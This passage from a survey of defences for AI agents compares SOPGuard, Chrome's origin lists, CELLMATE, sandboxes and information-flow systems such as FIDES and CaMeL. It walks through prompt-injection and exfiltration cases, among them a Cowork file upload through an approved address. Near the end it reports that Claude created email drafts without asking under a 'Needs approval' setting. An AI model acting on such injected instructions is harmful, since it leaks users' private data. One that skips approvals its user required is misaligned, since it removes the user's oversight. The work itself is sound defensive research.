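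SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero, with and without an attacker. Scores on four tests of ordinary usefulness changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points, and tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. Without SOPGuard, BrowserOS scored only 16% to 53% on three of those tests, so the tests might not reveal problems that a more capable agent would run into. SOPGuard also costs more to run because the model has to work out the labels.

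The zero doesn't include transfers the user approved, because Wang and colleagues treat those as the user's own actions, which by definition don't violate the policy. If people approved these pop-ups as readily as Claude Code's users approve commands, most of the stolen data would still get through. People might catch more of the bad transfers, since "from your bank to Reddit" is easier to judge than a line of shell script, but Wang and colleagues did not test users.

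The labels are also only as reliable as the model that assigns them. An attacker can plant text meant to make the model label the private data as coming from the attacker's own page. Wang and colleagues tried this, and violations rose only slightly, even when they made many more attempts to refine the text. Still, only the comparison in the third step is deterministic.

Scanning pages for planted instructions worked less well. WebSentinel, one of the five detectors tested, missed at most 1% of the poisoned pages but raised false alarms on 6% to 44% of clean ones. Another, BrowseSafe, missed 41% to 64% of the poisoned pages.

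### Chrome's lists of origins

Google launched auto browse, which lets Gemini carry out tasks in Chrome, on January 28, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). The design behind it limits which sites a task can involve. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains how it is meant to work:

1. The model that plans the task proposes the sites it wants to use.
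2. A separate "gating function" decides which of them are relevant to the task. It doesn't see web pages, so a page can't argue for its own inclusion.
3. Chrome puts each approved origin on one of two lists. The agent may only read the origins on the first, but may also click and type on those on the second.
4. Chrome doesn't show the model any frame whose origin is on neither list.
5. Before each action, another model, called the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal. It sees a description of the action but not the page.
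6. If the critic rejects the action, the planning model tries again. After repeated failures it can return control to the user.

The planning model can request more sites during a task, but each new one has to pass the same kind of check. Chrome also requires any web address written by the model to be a known, public one, because an address can carry stolen data, as in the ping attack on Claude Code. SOPGuard's published design checks only what the agent types into pages.

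Ordinary code enforces the lists, so an agent that is following injected instructions can't add a site by itself. But a model decides which sites are relevant, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner question how well that decision would withstand malicious input. An attacker may still influence what the planning model proposes, just as an attacker may influence the commands that Claude Code's reviewer judges. The lists also don't restrict where data goes within a task, so anything the agent reads on one approved site can go to any site where it may type.

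Google offers up to $20,000 for reports of serious flaws, including breaches of these boundaries, so it treats them as more than a way to make attacks harder. But Parker notes that the first version had only the list of sites where the agent may both read and act. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* now says that Gemini keeps to the websites and actions relevant to the task, without mentioning separate lists.

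### Rules written by the websites

Chrome's lists control where an agent may act, but not what it may do there. A rule about clicks would help little, because a click in the same place might open an email on one page and delete it on another. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes checking the requests the browser sends to a site's server, because a request to place an order is the same whichever button the agent pressed.

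The website would publish a list of these requests and what each one does. It would also supply ready-made policies, such as "view the cart" or "place an order up to a certain amount". A model reads the user's instructions and the policy descriptions, but no web pages, and picks the smallest set of policies that covers the task. The user confirms the choice, and CELLMATE then blocks requests the policies don't allow.

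If a user allows an order under $50, an agent manipulated by a prompt injection could place two orders of $49 each unless the policy also limits the number of orders. CELLMATE can therefore count requests and allow only one.

Three leading models chose exactly the right policies for more than 94% of tasks in each category. They were less reliable when they also had to fill in details such as a spending limit, getting both right in 81% to 97% of the shopping tasks where this applied. To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker already had full control of the agent and scripted 12 attacks on the coding site GitLab. CELLMATE blocked all of them, but it made pages take 7.25% to 15% longer to load.

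Those attacks all needed actions that the policies forbade. CELLMATE doesn't track data, so if an agent is allowed to post comments, an attacker who controls it can choose what the comments contain. It also depends on each website to write a complete list and keep it up to date. Where the list has gaps, users have only the protection they had before. Many sites would probably leave gaps, as they have when using tokens to block forged requests.

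Some websites can already supply a little of this information through WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets sites offer tools directly to agents. Google (2026) advises developers to label any tool with serious consequences, such as transferring money, so that the browser can ask the user first. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, each tool works only on the page that provides it, but ChatGPT can work across tabs. So the model could still carry what it has read on one page to another.

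### A stricter rule from Trail of Bits

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* starts from where data travels. The security company distinguishes four trust zones: the agent's conversation with the user, the outside servers that run the model, the websites the user visits, and the rest of the internet. It then describes four harmful ways of moving data between them:

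- Untrusted text enters the conversation, as in a prompt injection.
- Private data from a website enters the conversation.
- Data from the conversation changes the user's state on a website. For example, the agent might log the user in to an attacker's account, where the user then enters something private.
- Data from the conversation leaves for the internet.

Theft from another site requires the first, second and fourth of these. Trail of Bits proposes to block the last step with a rule based on everything the agent has read. The agent may send requests anywhere while the conversation contains nothing from any website. Once it contains text from one origin, the agent may contact only that origin. Once it contains text from two or more, the agent may contact none, because nobody can tell which text influenced the model. Search results count as text from several origins, so the agent can search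 the web only at the start.

The rule needs no judgement from a model or a user, but it prevents most tasks that involve several sites. As a quicker fix, Trail of Bits suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins. This also limits the agent, unless the user logs in again in that browser.

### What agents ask before they visit a site

OpenAI now offers something close to that separate browser. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs on another computer and doesn't use the cookies or logins on the user's device. But users can sign in to sites there and stay signed in for later tasks, and the separation protects them less as they add accounts.

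By default, ChatGPT asks before it visits each new website in the cloud browser. Users can instead have ChatGPT review each address and ask only if it seems unsafe, or they can allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Codex also asks about each new site when it works in Chrome, but it identifies a site by its host alone, which is broader than an origin.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes, in which Claude asks before each action, reviews its actions automatically, or skips the checks. Automatic review is the default in the Cowork side panel, the newer version of the extension. Users who approve actions by hand can still give a website standing permission by clicking "Allow all for this website".

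In Chrome, the user reviews a plan before Gemini starts. Google warns that Gemini chooses which sites to use and may share personal information with them. It also says Gemini aims to ask before steps such as sending messages or submitting forms.

The companies treat payment differently. Google may have the user take over to complete a payment, OpenAI's agent asks for confirmation in the chat, and Anthropic prohibits Claude from making purchases in any mode.

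### A shopping task that has to cross sites

The main objection to this separation is that useful tasks inherently cross sites. Parker gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. A rule that forbids every crossing would protect the user mainly by preventing the agent from doing useful work.

Suppose a user asks an agent to take the 12 ingredients of a recipe on `recipes.example`, add them to a cart at `shop.example`, and have them delivered to the address in an email at `mail.example`. The agent has to carry the ingredient list from the recipe site to the shop, and the address from the email to the shop. An attacker has left a comment under the recipe containing an instruction to send the user's address either to the recipe site's public comments or to the attacker's own site.

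The table covers the case where the agent has fallen for the instruction. It includes only the rules about sites and data, not the critic or the extra confirmations before important actions. For Chrome, it uses the full design with both lists, where the agent may act only at the shop. For CELLMATE, it covers the case where the sites have supplied policies and the user has approved the right ones.

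| Design | Ingredients to the shop | Address to the shop | Address to the recipe comments | Address to the attacker's site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOPGuard | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Chrome's two lists | Allows | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| CELLMATE | Allows | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| Trail of Bits' rule | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Allows after site approval | Allows after site approval | Allows after site approval | Asks |

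Trail of Bits' rule prevents both the theft and the shopping, because after reading the recipe, the agent can contact only the recipe site. The user could paste the ingredients into a new conversation, but they wanted the agent to do that part of the job.

SOPGuard lets the task continue but may show the user many pop-ups. If the agent types each ingredient into the shop's search box, the user sees 12 pop-ups for the ingredients and one for the address. The attacker's request could then be the fourteenth pop-up, after the user has approved the first 13.

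With its default settings, ChatGPT's cloud browser would ask the user for permission only three times, once for each site. Approving all three would let data flow from any site to any other, which makes six possible flows, but this task needs only two. Someone who allows the recipe site probably wants ChatGPT to read the recipe, not to post private information under it.

Remembering the direction of each approval would be a reasonable compromise. The user would approve "recipe site to shop" and "email to shop" once each for this task. An attempt to move data from the email to the recipe site would then trigger a new prompt. The user would see two expected prompts instead of 13, so the unexpected, dangerous one would be easier to notice.

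Chrome's full design and CELLMATE do best here because they can determine from the user's request, before the agent reads any page, that the agent has no reason to post on the recipe site. Chrome's first version, with only one list, would not have distinguished reading the site from posting on it, so the critic or a confirmation before submitting the comment would have had to stop the theft.

The objection therefore rules out a ban on all crossings between sites, but not a limit on which ones an agent may make. Such a limit is harder to set when the request is vague, such as "Plan a weekend away," which doesn't mention any sites. CELLMATE would grant no access until the user named the sites, while Chrome would let the agent add sites as it went, relying on a model to judge each one.

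An agent can leak private data even when the list of permitted crossings between sites is right. The task allows data from the email site to reach the shop. If the shop passes delivery notes to independent sellers, and the attacker is one of them, the planted text could make the agent copy a private message into the note. Chrome's lists and CELLMATE would permit this if the agent may fill in delivery notes. SOPGuard would show a pop-up, but it would name the same two sites as the pop-up for the legitimate request to copy the address. To distinguish these requests, the software would need a rule about which data from the email account may go to the shop.

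## Sandboxes and rules on where data may flow

Containment is whatever still protects the user after a wrong approval or a successful prompt injection. For example, a rule about which emails an agent may send to a shop has to work even when the agent is already following an attacker's instructions.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal security exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included a step to read a file of cloud passwords and send the contents to an outside address, which the agent did in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Only limiting which files the agent could read or which addresses it could contact would have helped.

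A sandbox sets limits of this kind on what a program can reach. Information-flow control restricts where data may go after the program has it. In the shopping task, a sandbox would have to let the agent reach both the email and the shop, so it couldn't stop the agent from putting a private message in the delivery note.

### Protected View and the browser sandbox

Office's Protected View opens a document in a process with most of its rights removed. If the document exploits a bug in Word, the attacker takes over a process that can do very little. But clicking "Enable Editing", as macro lures told people to do, reopens the document with Word's normal rights.

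Browsers run web pages in similar sandboxed processes, which Chrome later also used to keep sites apart. A web page has no "Enable Editing" button, so an attacker must either exploit a browser bug to escape or persuade the user to run something outside the browser, as in ClickFix. Protected View needed an easier way out because people often have to edit the documents they receive. Coding agents have a similar need, because ordinary programming often involves downloading packages or changing files elsewhere on the machine.

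### Sandboxes in coding agents

The sandboxes in coding agents rely on features of the operating system. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that on Macs, Cursor uses the same feature that underlies Chrome's sandbox. The operating system applies the sandbox's limits to a command while it runs and to any programs it starts, so an agent that can't delete a file with `rm` can't delete it with a Python function either.

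According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can by default write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It has no direct network connection. A proxy outside the sandbox forwards its traffic, but only to approved addresses. The ping attack that got past Claude Code's list of commands would fail in the sandbox because its traffic can't leave.

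Commands can still read almost the whole computer by default, including files containing passwords. The file and network limits depend on each other. A hijacked agent could send those passwords out if there were no network limit, and without the file limit it could get network access by altering a program that runs outside the sandbox. Claude Code also blocks sandboxed commands from changing its settings files, where they could add a hook that later runs with the user's full rights. For the same reason, Zed never lets its agent request permission to write to a project's `.git` folder.

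The products differ in what happens when a task needs more:

- **Codex** uses its sandbox by default, with the network off, and asks before going beyond it, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*.
- **Zed** also uses a sandbox by default. The agent can request extra privileges and has to give a reason, but if an injection has taken over the agent, the attacker can influence the reason.
- **Claude Code** leaves its sandbox off until the user turns it on. It then asks about each new network address, or has the model reviewer decide in auto mode.

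If a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may retry it outside the sandbox. This usually requires approval, but an existing allow rule counts as approval. Someone who has allowed all commands that use `curl`, a tool for transferring data over the web, has also allowed `curl` to run unsandboxed without a prompt. Users can turn these retries off. By default, Claude Code also runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox can't start.

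Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, so someone who used to see 50 would see eight. Seeing fewer prompts should slow habituation. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so the sandbox probably protects people far more by limiting what commands can do than by keeping people alert.

Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic calls them "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Docker, a common tool for packaging software, doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so anyone who needs it has to run it outside. OpenAI faced a similar problem when it built Codex's sandbox for Windows, because tight limits on writing files would have meant constant approval requests.

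Anthropic chose a stricter design for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, because it didn't expect those users to be able to judge shell commands. At first the whole agent ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, with access only to the user's chosen folder and Claude's settings. No part of the system could grant an exception. But when the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't explain the problem, so Anthropic moved the agent out of the virtual machine and kept running its commands inside it.

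### Theft through an approved address

Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers, so its proxy allowed traffic to `api.anthropic.com`. Someone outside the company reported an attack that exploited this:

1. The attacker gets a file into the user's folder. It contains hidden instructions and an API key, a password for programs, that belongs to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. Claude reads the file and follows the instructions.
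3. It reads other files in the folder and uploads them to Anthropic's file storage with the attacker's key.
4. The proxy sees an approved address and lets the upload through, and the files land in the attacker's account.

The sandbox worked as designed, but the attacker still got the files. Anthropic now treats approving an address as permitting everything a program can do there. It also added a proxy that rejects any request to Anthropic's servers that lacks the session's own credential.

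Anthropic could make this repair because it runs the service and can recognise a legitimate request. A user who approves `github.com` has no such check. Claude Code's proxy checks the site's name but by default doesn't inspect the contents of encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish an upload to the user's account from one to an attacker's.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) said that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". Its current documentation more accurately warns that the sandbox is not a complete isolation boundary. Willison (2026) praises the company's account of its failures because makers rarely document sandboxes well enough for outsiders to know how far to trust them.

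Claude Code can also hide a password from the commands that use it. Each command gets a placeholder, and the proxy swaps in the real password on requests to approved addresses. An attacker can't steal the password from the command, but a hijacked agent can still send requests that use it, which makes the proxy a confused deputy (a program tricked into misusing its authority).

### Labels and two rules

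Like SOPGuard, information-flow control labels each piece of data and anything the agent makes from it. The label usually records whether an attacker could have written the data (integrity) and who may read it (confidentiality).

If the agent makes *z* from *x* and *y*, the label of *z* is

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read *x*, and Ben, Cat and Dev may read *y*, then only Ben and Cat may read a value *z* computed from both.

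Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, propose two basic rules, which ordinary software checks before each tool call:

- **Trusted action:** a call with real consequences may run only if no untrusted data influenced it.
- **Permitted flow:** data may go out only if every recipient may read it.

The first rule can be narrower. For a message, the software might require the choice of tool and the recipient to be trusted, but allow untrusted text in the body.

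### How CaMeL and FIDES keep the planner away from untrusted text

Under the first rule, an ordinary agent soon gets stuck, because once it has read one web page or email from a stranger, everything it decides counts as untrusted. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this by dividing the work between two models, an idea Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model chooses the tool calls without reading untrusted text, while a quarantined model with no tools reads that text.

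In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, the planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers and checks the tags at each tool call. The plan can't depend on what the tools return, so an email can't add a step to it.

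FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data and shows the planning model only a name for it, such as `#read_emails_0`. The planning model can pass that name to another tool without seeing the contents. It can also open the data, but FIDES then treats its later decisions as untrusted.

### One email task through the labels

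Suppose Dana asks FIDES to summarise the last three emails about a project and send the summary to Lee, Dana's manager. The first email is from Omar to Dana and Lee, and the second is from Lee to Dana. The third is from a stranger and contains an instruction to forward Omar's email to the stranger's address. FIDES treats the sender and recipients of each email as the people permitted to read it.

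| Step | Trusted? | Who may read the data |
|---|---|---|
| Dana makes the request | Yes | Anyone |
| FIDES fetches the emails and stores them under names | No | Omar's: Dana, Lee, Omar. Lee's: Dana, Lee. The stranger's: Dana, the stranger |
| The quarantined model writes a summary | No | Dana |
| The planning model sends the stored summary to Lee | Tool and recipient yes, text no | Dana |

Only Dana was allowed to read all three emails, so the permitted-flow rule alone would stop the summary from going to Lee. But in the set-up that *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes, a tool that sends data has to satisfy only one of the rules. The planning model chose the tool and the recipient from Dana's request alone, so this is a trusted action, and the software treats it as Dana's own decision to share the summary.

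An ordinary agent would have read the emails itself. If it then tried to forward Omar's email to the stranger, the call would break both rules, because an untrusted email had influenced the agent and the stranger may not read Omar's message. The software would block the theft, but also the summary to Lee, for the same reasons. FIDES can send the summary because the planning model never received the stranger's text.

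The stranger can still get the quarantined model to write an empty or false summary. The fraudulent bank account in the supplier briefing could get into a summary this way. But the summary would keep its untrusted label, unlike a file that has lost its Mark of the Web, so a payment tool that accepts only trusted account numbers would reject the fraudulent account number.

Some tasks require the planning model to learn something from the emails. If Dana wants a calendar entry for any meeting request, FIDES can have the quarantined model answer only "yes" or "no" to whether an email contains one. A one-word answer like this can't carry an instruction, so a rule can let the planning model act on it. A second query then passes the date and time directly to the calendar tool. An attacker could still create a false meeting, but couldn't turn the calendar task into a payment.

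The labels would not have stopped the theft in Anthropic's phishing exercise, because FIDES treats whatever the user types as trusted. They could have stopped the upload from Cowork if the malicious file had been labeled untrusted. A sandbox and labels therefore cover different failures.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o, also from 2024, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without rules. With the rules on, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. The table shows the share of tasks each completed when not under attack.

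| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered much of the drop in completed tasks that the rules caused, except in travel, where many tools were safe to use with untrusted data and GPT-4o struggled with the stored names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o. Part of the drop was therefore due to weak models, and these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

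Accounts differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks on AgentDojo while performing tasks about as well as an ordinary agent. Kolluri and colleagues put the reduction from systems such as CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30%.

Better models can't remove all of the loss. Many of the banking tasks involved reading a file and following its instructions, such as scheduling a payment, and FIDES blocked most of these, as intended. The software can't distinguish an honest bill from a fraudster's email with a new account number, so a design that lets the agent pay the first without further checks will also let it pay the second.

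### Fewer approvals with PRUDENTIA

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair. An agent without labels looks more capable only because nobody counts the approvals a careful user would have to give. Their successor to FIDES, PRUDENTIA, shows the planning model the labels and rules so that it can avoid steps that would need approval. They counted the approvals each agent needed on AgentDojo, here with OpenAI's o3-mini:

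| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed in all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

PRUDENTIA improved more on FIDES with another model, o4-mini, where it cut approvals from 36.8 to 19.2 and completed slightly fewer tasks.

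PRUDENTIA was also tested on WASP, a set of attacks in imitations of GitLab and Reddit. Between 15% and 61% of the attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, depending on the model and site. None succeeded against PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. However, the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the planning model never had to read anything a stranger had written.

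The argument about approvals is good if the alternative is a person who is asked to approve every consequential action. But Claude Code now uses a model reviewer by default, and Kolluri and colleagues didn't compare PRUDENTIA with one. They also assume that people stop every malicious call they are asked to approve, which is very optimistic given how few Anthropic's testers stopped.

This matters most for a feature called endorsement. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email once instead of answering ten approval prompts. Endorsement has the same risk as other standing grants. If the user is wrong about the email, the agent's planning model reads the attacker's text as trusted, and the rule against untrusted actions no longer applies to it.

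### Who writes the labels?

Someone has to decide which data is untrusted, who may read it and what each tool may do. For their test, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if the benchmark contained an attack that used it. That gave them a clear baseline, but it also meant the labels covered every place an attack could appear. A company that labels its own email, files and databases won't have a list of those places, and if it wrongly marks a source as trusted, an injection in that source can get past the rules.

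Labels can be useful even when they are incomplete. *APPA* (2026) accepts unlabelled tools alongside fully described ones, much as some programming languages let programmers declare the types of only some variables. Companies could therefore label the most dangerous tools first, such as those for payments and outgoing email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to systems in which several agents pass work to each other.

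### When everything becomes untrusted

Strict labels spread through a long task, just as the internet mark would spread through an agent's briefings. Researchers call this label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) simulated systems of different sizes and layouts and found that size and how designers divided tools among agents both made a large difference, but that no layout fully prevented the loss.

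The alternative is to remove labels that don't belong, which requires knowing what influenced the model. The standard method assumes that everything the model read influenced it. In *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), FIDES raised false alarms in 94 of 140 test cases where no data had passed from the source to the destination. The paper's own tracker, NeuroTaint, raised one, but it did worse than FIDES on 14 cases with overlapping topics.

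*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected each tool call and drops the labels of the others. On AgentDojo, with the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past the integrity rule. But in 3.9% of the runs it dropped a label it should have kept. That is a reasonable trade for an agent that would otherwise be useless, but the guarantee now depends partly on an estimate, as it does with SOPGuard's labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with ones that record how much information an output carries about its source.

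Labels can also miss leaks. Suppose an agent reads a private test result and books a specialist only if the result is bad. The booking contains no text from the result, but anyone who sees it can guess that the result was bad. FIDES missed 23 of the 40 cases in *Ghost in the Agent* where data influenced an agent's choices indirectly like this. Costa and colleagues had decided not to guarantee protection against such leaks, because doing so would prevent the agent from taking almost any visible action after reading something private.

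### What 21 proposals and five products offer

CaMeL and FIDES apply the same rules to every user. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposals, published between 2024 and 2026, that let users have their own. They looked for three qualities:

- Twelve proposals require little effort from users, who can write rules in ordinary language or let the system predict them.
- Eleven express the rules in a formal way, such as labels or logic.
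- Twelve enforce the rules deterministically.

Michael and Roesner conclude that none of the systems they surveyed fully combines low user effort, deterministic enforcement and formally grounded rules. PRUDENTIA comes close but requires too much effort from its users. CELLMATE, which has ready-made policies for websites, is one of five systems that combine low effort with deterministic enforcement, but it lacks formally grounded rules. The conclusion depends on the word "fully", because the survey lists one system, FORGE, under all three headings. FORGE uses a model to translate the user's words into formal rules, so it may reliably enforce something the user didn't mean.

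None of the 21 proves that its enforcement code is correct, though this code is a small enough part of an agent that checking it seems feasible.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Most relied on frequent permission prompts. In chat mode, ChatGPT asked before every action that had a permission setting, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. In agent mode, which used a remote browser, they could not set any permissions, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking.

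Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even under its "Needs approval" setting. According to the log, Claude had marked the action as not requiring approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and told Anthropic in July. A draft does little harm by itself, but the user had chosen to approve actions personally and had no sign that a model was making that decision instead. Codex was more open about this because automatic review was a separate setting, which users could turn off, though only for all tools at once.

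These products change quickly, and ChatGPT's cloud browser now asks before visiting each new site. Most already let users change permissions later, which only six of the 21 proposals in the research clearly allow. Cowork was a partial exception, because a reopened session kept its access to files and the researchers found no way to withdraw that access within the app.
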